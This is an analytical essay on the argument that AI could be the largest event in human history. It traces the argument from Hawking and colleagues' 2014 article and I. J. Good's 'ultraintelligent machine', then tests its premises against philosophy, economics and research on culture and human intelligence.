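# Intelligence and the value of civilisation: the argument that AI could be the largest event in human history

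## The argument and where it comes from

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could be the largest event in human history is short. Human intelligence produced the good things of civilisation, from medicine to music. Machines could make far more intelligence available than people have now, so building them could change human life more than anything before. Versions of this argument have circulated since about 1960. It reached a wide public in May 2014 through an article in the *Independent*, a British newspaper, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI.

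In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) responded to a Hollywood film by warning against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence, they argued, but most people would hope for an end to war, disease and poverty. They concluded that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history", but added that it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Most of the rest of the article discusses those risks: autonomous weapons in the near term, economic dislocation after that, and in the long run machines that nobody can control.

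The four did not set their reasoning out in steps, and they left one step unstated. With that step restored, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence.
2. Machines can greatly expand the intelligence available.
3. Lack of intelligence is a main limit on what people can achieve, so more of it removes limits.

Therefore, advanced AI could be the largest event in human history.

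Hawking and colleagues supported the second premise by pointing out that no physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than a human brain. This is a good reason to think such machines are possible, but it does not show whether anyone will find the right arrangement or how much better than a brain it would be.

The conclusion also needs a third premise, which they left out, that people are now short of intelligence. Every loaf of bread is a product of an oven, but a baker who has run out of flour gains nothing from a second oven. Intelligence could likewise have contributed to everything people value without being what they lack now. The hope of ending war, disease and poverty assumes that these persist at least partly because people have not been clever enough to end them, which is easier to believe of disease than of war.

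### An event of unknown sign

The conclusion is about the size of the event and leaves open whether it would be good or bad. Hawking and colleagues wrote that humanity might face "the best or worst thing" in its history. Someone who expects disaster from AI can accept the whole argument, because if a machine wiped out humanity, that would be as large an event as any could be. The premises are neutral too, since intelligence lets people both cure diseases and design weapons, and a machine with more of it could do more of either. The four scientists thought that the short-term effects would depend on who controls AI, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it.

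Much of this neutrality comes from what AI researchers mean by intelligence: the ability to choose actions that one can expect to achieve one's goals, across many kinds of task. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traced the core of the definition to Aristotle, who observed that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Later thinkers made it exact. An agent, which is anything that perceives and acts, has several actions open to it. Each action *a* could lead to various outcomes *o*, each with some probability *P* and some value to the agent, its utility *U*. The intelligent choice is the action with the highest expected utility:

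EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

In words, the formula multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the action, and adds up the results. Antoine Arnauld proposed averaging over outcomes like this in the seventeenth century, and Daniel Bernoulli replaced sums of money with utility in the eighteenth. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency behaves as if it were maximising such a sum. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The formula doesn't restrict what *U* may be, so a poisoner who picks the most reliable poison chooses well by this standard.

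The words "across many kinds of task" also matter. In an interview with Pomeroy, in *The promises and perils of AI*, Russell counted even a thermostat as an agent, since it senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off to suit, but it does only that one job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Superintelligence is AI more capable than people, or than large organisations of people, across a very broad range of tasks. Russell treats the two terms as meaning much the same thing, because a machine with human breadth would almost certainly be far ahead of people in many areas already, given the speed and memory of computers. He prefers "general-purpose AI", partly because it sounds less threatening. The distinction is still useful, because a machine could match a competent person at everything and fall well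 short of what a large research institute can do.

Russell also warned against treating intelligence as a single scale. A search engine, he noted, has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while the reverse is true of a chess program. He concluded that there will be no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. To "greatly expand the intelligence available" would therefore mean adding many different abilities, perhaps at very different rates.

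The first premise also needs a distinction between instrumental value, which something has because of what it brings about, and final value, which it has for its own sake. A vaccine has instrumental value because people want it for the health it protects. Friendship and the enjoyment of music are common examples of things with final value. If intelligence produced the vaccine and the symphony, it has a great deal of instrumental value, but it does not follow that intelligence has final value as well.

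### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea is much older than the newspaper article. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, follows Turing's lecture with a 1959 report by Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime German ciphers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that once a machine could design a better one, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving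 human beings.

Three years later, Good (1962) was more definite about what the machines would achieve. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* predicted an explosive development in science, with medicine making giant strides every month and human scientists perhaps playing a lesser role. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He also expected the machines to cause overpopulation once they had eliminated disease, and unemployment once they had designed efficient robots. He thought they would need to give useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence caused, and could do so only if properly "motivated".

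In a bracketed note at the end of Good's chapter, an editor of the volume wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor added that human scientists might have the advantage in some fields because their clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, has aged badly, but the objection remains a reasonable doubt about the third premise, that more intelligence removes limits.

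Good's best-known statement of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with any single person, so the bar is lower than for a superintelligence that outdoes whole organisations. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so Good inferred that such a machine could design better ones, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". In a sentence that writers on AI have repeated ever since, he concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

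Quotations of Good's sentence often leave out the proviso, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complained in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an online extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. For example, History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* puts a full stop where Good had a comma. Good is partly to blame, since he repeated the "last invention" claim without the condition in his own conclusions. Leaving out the proviso turns the sentence into an unconditional prediction that machines will do all further inventing. Good made this depend on people being able to control the machine, and he expected them to learn how from the machine itself. They would therefore need grounds for trusting the machine before they could trust its advice on control. The writer Vernor Vinge did quote the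 proviso, in *Technological Singularity*, but he thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Barrat noticed a second omission. Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." This is an extreme form of the third premise, in which a lack of intelligence is likely to kill everyone. Good did little to argue for it. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve social problems, including those it created itself and those created by "microbes and men". Barrat connects the sentence with the nuclear arms race and with Good's wartime experience of computers helping to defeat an enemy, which is plausible but is his own inference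 as a biographer.

Good later changed his mind about whether the effect would be beneficial or harmful, but not about how much was at stake. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers that Good's assistant had kept, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

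Good had allowed for both outcomes in 1965, when he tried to estimate the machine's value in money. The economist C. F. Carter had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good used this sum as a unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £100 quadrillion, "although the sign is uncertain". The figure is partly a joke, but the method applies the first premise to one man, measuring a thinker's worth by what his thinking brings about. The uncertain sign means that the machine's value could be negative, and the argument does little to settle whether it would be.

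### How the wording changed after 2014

Within a year of the *Independent* article, many more people had put their names to the first premise. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter calling for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, repeats the sentence about what civilisation has to offer almost word for word. More than 8,000 people signed, among them Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who later took opposing sides over how dangerous AI is. Signing did not mean accepting the full argument, because the letter leaves out the claim about the biggest event in history. It also omits war from the evils that AI might help to end. In September 2025 the same institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there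 is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely, and strong public support. The two letters are consistent, since people who think the stakes are enormous have reason to want both the benefits of AI and limits on its development.

Russell (2015) openly stated the missing third premise at about the same time. In *Why robots must share our values*, a video for the World Economic Forum, he said that if people can amplify their intelligence, "there is no limit to where the human race can go". This claim is much stronger than the argument needs. For AI to be a very large event, intelligence only has to be one of several main limits.

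Hawking returned to the subject when he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge on 19 October 2016. In *LCFI Launch*, Hawking (2016) softened the article's conclusion, saying that the creation of AI "could be" rather than "would be" the largest event, and in the history of "our civilisation" rather than "human history". The University of Cambridge's press office, in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, described the speech as putting AI on a par with the industrial revolution, a smaller claim still. Huw Price, the centre's academic director, made a larger claim, calling the creation of machine intelligence a likely "once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event". None of them explained how to measure the size of an event.

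Hawking altered the first premise too. In 2016 he said that everything civilisation "has achieved" is a product of human intelligence, and gave mastering fire, growing food and understanding the cosmos as examples. It is hard to see how any of these could have happened without somebody working something out. The 2014 wording covered everything civilisation "has to offer", which is everything in it that makes life better for its people and may include company, safety and a sense of belonging. Someone who doubts that friendship is a product of intelligence can object to that wording, but has hardly any objection to the 2016 one. However, the narrower claim also supports less, since it no longer covers everything people value.

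Russell made a still broader claim in an interview about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, published by getAbstract as *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. He said that every technology, and in fact "our entire civilization", is the product of our intelligence. Taken literally, that includes wars and prisons. He also said "the product", as he had in the 2015 video, whereas the article and Hawking's speech use "a product". "A product" leaves room for other causes, such as luck, cooperation or natural resources, which "the product" seems to exclude. It would be unfair to read much into a single word from an interview, but the weaker claim is easier to defend, and the argument doesn't need the stronger one.

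Russell did not weaken the conclusion. In *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he directs at Berkeley, announced a series of lectures on "the most profound change in human history", the first of which was titled *The Biggest Event in Human History*. In the 2022 essay he made the third premise more practical. Good had imagined machines making discoveries, whereas Russell argued that general-purpose AI could use existing technology to bring everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, a gain he also estimated in dollars. On this view, there are too few skilled people to design, organise and build, and AI would make up the shortage.

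By then he no longer spoke of "no limit". He expected land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive, and he thought that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology. He also drew a darker conclusion from the same starting point. Human intelligence gives people power over the world and other species, so people who build something more intelligent than themselves face the problem of keeping power over it for ever.

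All these versions leave the same questions open. If civilisation's goods are products of intelligence, it matters whether that intelligence came from a few gifted people or many generations together, how much else was needed, and whether intelligence is valuable only for what it produces. If machines can expand the supply, it matters how far they can surpass people and whether anything stops them. The premise about limits raises the most practical question, of which obstacles better thinking would overcome and which come from shortages of time, materials or goodwill that no amount of thinking makes up for. The conclusion needs a measure for comparing AI with the beginning of farming or the industrial revolution.

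## What it means for a civilisation's value to depend on intelligence

The statement that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence could mean at least four things:

- (a) Intelligence helped to cause every good thing in civilisation.
- (b) Without intelligence, none of those goods would exist.
- (c) More intelligence would bring more good.
- (d) Intelligence is itself part of what is good about a civilisation.

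Claims (a) and (b) are similar but not the same. For example, watering roses an hour before a rainstorm helps them flower, but they would have flowered anyway. The difference hardly matters for things people make. It is hard to imagine a bridge or a sonnet coming about without any thought, so both claims are easy to grant. Claim (d) is about final value, and it could be true even if intelligence had never produced anything. The argument about AI depends on (c), because AI would add to the intelligence that people already have.

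Advocates often move directly from (b) to (c). Tegmark said in the Future of Life Institute's *Life 3.0* (2017) that "everything I love about civilization is a product of intelligence", "so" amplifying intelligence with AI could make it possible to solve today's thorny problems. Russell used the same "so" in his 2015 video, and the article by Hawking and colleagues joins the two claims with only a semicolon. But (c) does not follow from (a) or (b), as is clear from other things that civilisation needs.

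### Oxygen, hands and language

Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, asked how much oxygen a planet's air must contain before its inhabitants can develop advanced technology. Their answer depends on fire, because copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C, and early metalworkers reached high temperatures by burning wood or charcoal in the open air. In experiments, paper needed about 16% oxygen to burn. Ignition is unlikely below 18.5% and certain only above 20%. Balbi and Frank settled on a threshold of about 18%, well above what animals need, so an intelligent species could evolve and still be unable to smelt metal. Fire may have been impossible on Earth for a few tens of millions of years, around 180 to 200 million years ago.

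If they are right, claim (b) is as true of oxygen as it is of intelligence. But adding oxygen to the air would not improve civilisation. The air today is 21% oxygen. Above 25%, lightning would be likely to start widespread fires, and about 35% is probably the most that vegetation could tolerate, although researchers disagree about the level at which the damage would become serious.

Philosophers have argued over a similar claim about hands since antiquity. Anaxagoras held that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. In *Parts of Animals*, Aristotle thought it more reasonable to say that humans have hands because they are the most intelligent, since nature gives a versatile tool to the animal best able to use it. Few biologists would now accept Aristotle's explanation, but both men thought hands and intelligence were connected. There would have been no surgery or violins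 without hands, but a third hand for everyone would add little. Similarly, nobody could teach medicine or draft a law without language, but doubling the number of words would not double the value of what people say.

Cooperation is also necessary for almost everything in civilisation, and more of it probably would help. So even if something is necessary, more of it could be useless, harmful or very valuable.

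### Dividing the credit

Mill's argument in *Principles of Political Economy* implies that no one can say how much of civilisation is due to intelligence and how much to everything else. Some writers had asked whether nature contributes more to farming or to manufacturing. Mill replied that when two conditions are equally necessary for a result, it is meaningless to assign a share of it to each, just as it is meaningless to ask which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty.

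He also had an unusually modest view of what people do, writing that they can only move things and that the properties of matter do the rest. A farmer moves a seed into the ground, and natural forces produce the root, stem and fruit. People use their skill and ingenuity mainly to discover which movements will have the effects they want. This ability is close to what AI researchers mean by intelligence, so in his account all human work depends partly, but never entirely, on intelligence.

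Causes have separate shares in a result only when they work independently of each other. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, one can fairly measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. That method fails when one man only makes mortar and his partner does all the laying, because measuring the mortar against the bricks would be absurd. It is equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height he owes to his genes and how many to his environment.

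Geneticists had tried to get round this by asking how much of the difference in height between people goes with differences in their genes. Lewontin objected that this is a different question, and that its answer holds only for the particular population and its range of environments. Even if genetic differences accounted for all the variation in a trait, a simple change in the environment could still transform it. Otherwise, he noted, inborn disorders of metabolism would be incurable. More than thirty years later, Northcott extended the critique, arguing that the statistical method is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes at all.

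The same caution applies to evidence about intelligence. Suppose the cleverest research teams make the most discoveries. That finding would cover only teams within the present range of human ability, working with present equipment and funds. It would be some reason to expect more discoveries from machines far above that range, but it would not measure how many more.

In moral philosophy the problem of credit has practical consequences, because people need to know where their help will do most good. Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, imagined a rescue that would save a hundred people only if four rescuers all took part. Each of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If each rescuer gets an equal share of the credit, twenty-five lives, going elsewhere looks better. But if one of them does so, the hundred die and only fifty people are saved. Parfit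 concluded that each rescuer should count as saving all hundred, with the help of the others. The credits then add up to 400 lives, though only a hundred people are saved. This is not a contradiction, because each credit measures how many of the hundred would die if that rescuer stayed away, rather than a share of the total.

In another version, four rescuers have already come, and a fifth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. Dividing the credit equally would assign twenty lives to the fifth for joining. But joining would save no one else, and the ten people elsewhere would die needlessly. The fifth rescuer may be just as strong as the other four, whose help was indispensable. Extra intelligence could likewise add nothing, even if the intelligence a civilisation already has is indispensable.

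### An example with two factors

Suppose that a civilisation's value depends only on intelligence and cooperation and that, to borrow Mill's numbers, it has six units of intelligence and five of cooperation. The units are imaginary, but they let us compare two rules. Under the first, value is intelligence multiplied by cooperation. Under the second, value depends only on the amount of whichever is scarcer, just as the number of complete pairs of shoes depends only on the number of left or right shoes, whichever is smaller.

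| Intelligence | Cooperation | Value if the two multiply | Value if the scarcer sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 6 |

Under both rules, removing either factor leaves no value, so evidence that both are necessary can't show which rule applies. One person could credit the whole value to intelligence and another to cooperation, and both would be right in the same sense that each of Parfit's four rescuers saved everyone. The rules differ over what happens when one factor grows. If the two multiply, doubling either doubles the total. If the scarcer factor sets the value, doubling intelligence adds nothing, because there is already more of it than can be used with the available cooperation. Doubling cooperation raises the value, but only up to six, where intelligence becomes the scarcer factor.

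Real societies presumably lie between the two, since people can often make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another, and economists have models for such cases. Even enthusiasts for AI do not usually think that intelligence is the only factor. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity and what the future of AI* (2025) quotes an essay in which Altman, the head of OpenAI, called intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress". He wrote that with an abundance of both, people could in theory have anything else, adding "and good governance" in brackets. If the scarcest factor sets the value, governance could matter more than intelligence or energy.

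One could reply that cooperation is a form of intelligence. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl applied the word "superintelligence" to religions, governments and companies, because they allow large communities to achieve what individuals cannot. His example was Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management introduced after the Second World War. Workers received selected information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. They need not have become cleverer as individuals. Counting cooperation as intelligence makes the first premise easier to defend, since cooperation is no longer a separate cause. But "more intelligence" would then have to include better institutions, and it is much less obvious that machines can supply those.

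### From a little less to a little more

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a better argument for (c) than the one from necessity. Bostrom and Ord considered a safe and affordable technology for raising human intelligence. Many people expect that its long-term consequences would be bad. Bostrom and Ord asked them whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead, and supposed that nearly all would say no. Someone who gives both answers must believe that the present level is a local optimum, better than the levels just above and just below it. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so Bostrom and Ord thought that such a person owes an explanation. Without one, they suspected a bias towards the status quo.

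To bring out the bias, they imagined that a chemical in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and that everyone takes a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the contamination. It would be absurd to add more of the chemical to prevent this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as raising intelligence in a world where the water was never contaminated.

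For some quantities, there is a good explanation of why the current level is about right. More oxygen in the air would make fires worse, and evolution would have weeded out hearts that were too large or too small for the body. Bostrom and Ord argued that evolution provides no similar reason to think that our current level of intelligence is about right. Larger brains used to be a disadvantage because they needed more food, which was scarce, and because large heads made birth dangerous. Both problems are now much smaller. Evolution also favours whatever helps people to reproduce, which need not be what makes their lives go well.

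This improves on (b) because it starts from losing a little intelligence rather than all of it. In the table's first row, if the scarcer factor sets the value, intelligence could fall from six to five and a half without harm. If a slight fall would actually do harm, then intelligence is not in surplus, and a slight rise should help unless the factors are exactly in balance.

Such a balance need not be a coincidence, however. A country that trains only as many engineers as its factories can employ would suffer from losing some of them and gain little from having more. Clarke (2020) argued in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that opponents of enhancement can meet the demand for an explanation in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test applies more narrowly than they thought. The second premise concerns a very large change, and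 Bostrom and Ord themselves accepted that the verdict is less definite for such changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum.

Prices provide another reason to believe (c). Mill observed that people pay for land but not for air, although they need both, because there is more air than anyone can use. People pay a good deal for the work of surgeons and engineers, which suggests that skilled thinking, unlike air, is scarce. But a price reflects what a little more of something is worth at the present supply. If machines made skilled thinking as plentiful as air, it might become nearly free, and progress would then depend on whatever was still scarce.

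### Goods that intelligence did not produce

Claims (a) and (b) are easy to accept when they are about what civilisation has to offer, but much harder to defend when they are about everything people value.

Medicine fits them best, since discovering, testing and distributing a vaccine takes deliberate work, but the vaccine works by provoking an immune system that nobody designed. Music fits well too. Bostrom and Ord imagined a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to make themselves as intelligent as modern people. They could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, which all require greater mental capacities than they had. This supports (b) and suggests that still greater intelligence might make possible goods that nobody can yet imagine.

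Friendship is a harder case because friends need some intelligence to understand each other, but they also need affection, loyalty and time together. Civilisation helps by bringing people together in cities and letting them keep in touch when they are apart. It doesn't follow that cleverer people make better friends, or that people are lonely because they reason badly.

A mountain landscape depends even less on intelligence. The mountains were there before anyone could admire them, although people built the path to the viewpoint and may have cleared the valley below. Mill listed fruit and wild honey among the few things that nature supplies ready for use, though people still have to find them. The pleasure of tasting honey also evolved. Bostrom and Ord noted that a sweet tooth may have helped human ancestors when high-calorie food was scarce. People later used their intelligence to make chocolate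 bars, which added a risk of diabetes.

The goods of civilisation are the things that people make, maintain and pass on together, and they are only some of the goods in a human life. Sunlight and the taste of honey are good whether or not there is a civilisation, and so, probably, is a parent's love for a child. Tegmark limited his claim to the goods of civilisation when he spoke of what he loves "about civilization". This limit makes the first premise much easier to accept, but it also means that AI could transform everything civilisation offers and leave some of what people care about most largely unchanged.

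Intelligence can still affect goods it did not produce. A surgeon who removes a cataract, for example, lets the patient see the mountains again. In his 2016 speech, Hawking hoped that AI might help undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to the natural world. Human intelligence did not create that world and helped to damage it, but more intelligence might still help repair it. Claim (c) can therefore be true of goods for which (a) and (b) are false, and someone with good enough evidence for (c) could argue for AI's importance without the first premise.

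## Individual minds and accumulated culture as sources of human achievement

The first premise attributes civilisation to "human intelligence", which could mean individual people's ability to reason, or everything that people have worked out and taught each other over thousands of years. Both count as intelligence in the AI researchers' sense, since a hunter who builds a warm snow house has chosen well whether he designed it himself or copied his uncle's. But the difference matters for the argument about AI. If civilisation came mainly from the reasoning of brilliant individuals, a machine that reasons better than any of them should achieve a great deal. One such machine might achieve much less if civilisation came mainly from teaching and copying.

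Researchers have mostly debated the roles of individual minds and accumulated culture in one achievement, the spread of humans across the world. Humans were once tropical foragers, but by 5,000 years ago they lived in almost every habitat on land, apart from Antarctica and some Pacific islands. No other land vertebrate has spread so widely. Psychologists and anthropologists disagree about how humans did it.

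### The cognitive niche

Animals defend themselves against predators by running, hiding or growing armour, and plants defend themselves by making poisons. Most species that eat them can overcome a new defence only by evolving, which takes many generations and gives the prey time to evolve too. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), argued that humans can overcome defences faster than other species can evolve new ones, because humans can reason about cause and effect. They can invent a trap, or a way of cooking the poison out of a root, within one lifetime. Humans also have language and cooperate with non-relatives, and Pinker thought that each of these abilities makes the others more useful. Language, for example, lets people trade know-how, which is ideal to trade because someone who teaches a friend to fish can still fish.

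To show how much reasoning goes into foraging, Pinker quoted an anthropologist's description of the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunting armadillos. The animals live in long burrows with several entrances, and the hunters can tell which burrows are occupied by a cloud of insects. They burn termite nests, fan the smoke into the burrow and block the holes where it comes out. Then they listen at the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes and missed the burrow, one of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it so that his companions could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

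Pinker noted that the hunters had inherited some of their methods from earlier generations, although the vine example looks like excellent individual reasoning. He still saw no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind, "other than what we call 'history'". That exception matters greatly to the first premise, because civilisation is a product of history. Pinker also wrote that modern science does not come naturally to people. In most times and places they have counted "one, two, many", and their untaught ideas about motion are closer to medieval physics than to Newton's. They learn science by extending their ideas about space and force to abstract subjects. So in his account, reasoning ability explains how people can learn medicine, but the existence of medicine also depends on generations of teaching.

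### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich replied in *The cultural niche* (2011) that people may be cleverer than other animals, but nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They credited cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve until they exceed what one person could invent. Henrich developed the idea in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). According to Living Ideas' *Book Review*, he argued that the turning point in human evolution came when people could build on inherited knowledge, rather than when they crossed a threshold of intelligence.

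Boyd and colleagues asked readers to imagine being alone on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. The local Inuit made their winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there were no trees. They hunted seals by waiting at breathing holes in the ice, sometimes for hours in the dark. Their only wood was driftwood, mostly spruce, which makes a poor bow, so they strengthened their bows by lashing a web of sinew to the back. Boyd and colleagues doubted that any newcomer could work all this out before freezing or starving.

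Sir John Franklin's expedition came close to testing whether intelligent people can survive in an unfamiliar place without the knowledge its inhabitants have accumulated. Franklin left Britain in 1845 with two ships, an extensive library and food for three years, and ice trapped the ships off King William Island. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years, as Boyd wrote in *Culture*. The Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and his men survived two winters on the island from 1903. Amundsen had the local people, the Netsilik, teach him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds.

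The comparison is imperfect because Franklin's men needed far more food in one place than a small Inuit group did, and lead from their tinned food may have weakened them. But they presumably had about the same natural intelligence as the Netsilik, and about two years to use it, so what they lacked was knowledge.

The history of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland fits the view that human power comes largely from tools. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the community had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and its numbers fell. The survivors remembered these tools but could not make them, even though they knew the land, had good reason to reinvent the tools, and had brains no worse than their grandparents'. When Inuit from Baffin Island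 arrived in about 1862 and reintroduced the tools, the Polar Inuit took them up at once and their population grew.

A tradition can contain knowledge that the people who follow it lack. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* recounts an example from *The Secret of Our Success* about bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. An intelligent cook who skipped a step, tasted the result and noticed nothing wrong would conclude that the step was useless. A chemist could find the cyanide, but only with methods that chemists have also built up over generations.

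Individual intelligence mattered too. Somebody had to notice that autumn skins were warmer, and Boyd and colleagues themselves pointed out that nobody has managed to raise a chimpanzee to live like a human. Neither intelligence nor culture achieves much alone. We can still ask how far a human mind surpasses an ape's before it has learned much from other people, and how much people need to understand to improve what they inherit.

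### Toddlers, apes and a wheel

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantities and causes, and included tracking a hidden reward and using a stick to reach one. The social tasks included copying a solution, following a gaze or a pointing finger, and working out what someone was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

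| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at the physical tasks but got about twice as many of the social ones right. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans start with a special talent for learning from others, which lets them acquire their other abilities. The result fits the cultural account well, but the children had been talking for about a year, and having only human experimenters may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks. The children also beat both species of ape at three of the four tasks about causes, the kind of reasoning that Pinker emphasised, though chimpanzees were better at using a stick.

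In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two other colleagues tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding it. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by choosing where to put a weight on each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first students to about 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of 154. But when students were asked which of two wheels would be faster, the later ones scored no better than the first, at about 4.5 out of 10.

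In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory, but this made little difference to the wheel's speed. That speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass starts. Most of the theories covered only one of these factors or neither, and students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it.

*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes an experiment by a team in Lyon, led by François Osiurak, who suspected that the test of understanding was at fault. One of its three answers, "no difference", was never correct, so a student who expected each answer to be right equally often would choose it a third of the time and always be wrong. The team built their own wheel, removed that answer from the test, and found that understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

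*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were correlated with faster wheels, but scores on the original kind of test were correlated with neither. Högberg and colleagues objected that the test measured skill at comparing wheels, but participants had practised building them. They also doubted that people choosing settings on a screen could reveal much about how human ancestors learned to make bows.

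The later experiments weaken the claim that technology can improve with no gain in understanding. But a few people with five attempts each still came close to the best possible wheel, and most only partly understood why it was fast. Derex has since moved towards the middle ground, arguing with Singh and several other colleagues in *Beyond social learning* that the emphasis on learning from others had distracted researchers from the other mechanisms by which culture evolves.

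### The collective brain

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) extended the cultural account from Arctic clothing to modern inventions. It compared people in a society to neurons in a brain, and argued that an invention is no more the work of a single genius than a thought is the work of a single neuron. New ideas come from luck, small improvements and combining existing ideas. Charles Goodyear, for example, discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally touched some to a hot stove. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before the versions that made Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan famous. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands.

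As Muthukrishna and Henrich admitted, these are examples rather than a systematic sample. They also show that individuals matter. Goodyear recognised what he had seen because he already knew about rubber's problems, and many people read Malthus without discovering natural selection. Muthukrishna said in an LSE press release, *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), that "to be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart". But in his and Henrich's simulation, cumulative culture was more likely to take off among ancestors who were already good at learning for themselves.

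They also argued that culture makes individuals cleverer, and that this helps explain why scores on intelligence tests have risen so much over time. *The origins of human cumulative culture* similarly claims that advanced human abilities evolved because people needed to pass on what they knew. If that is right, the first premise is also true in reverse, and human intelligence is partly a product of civilisation.

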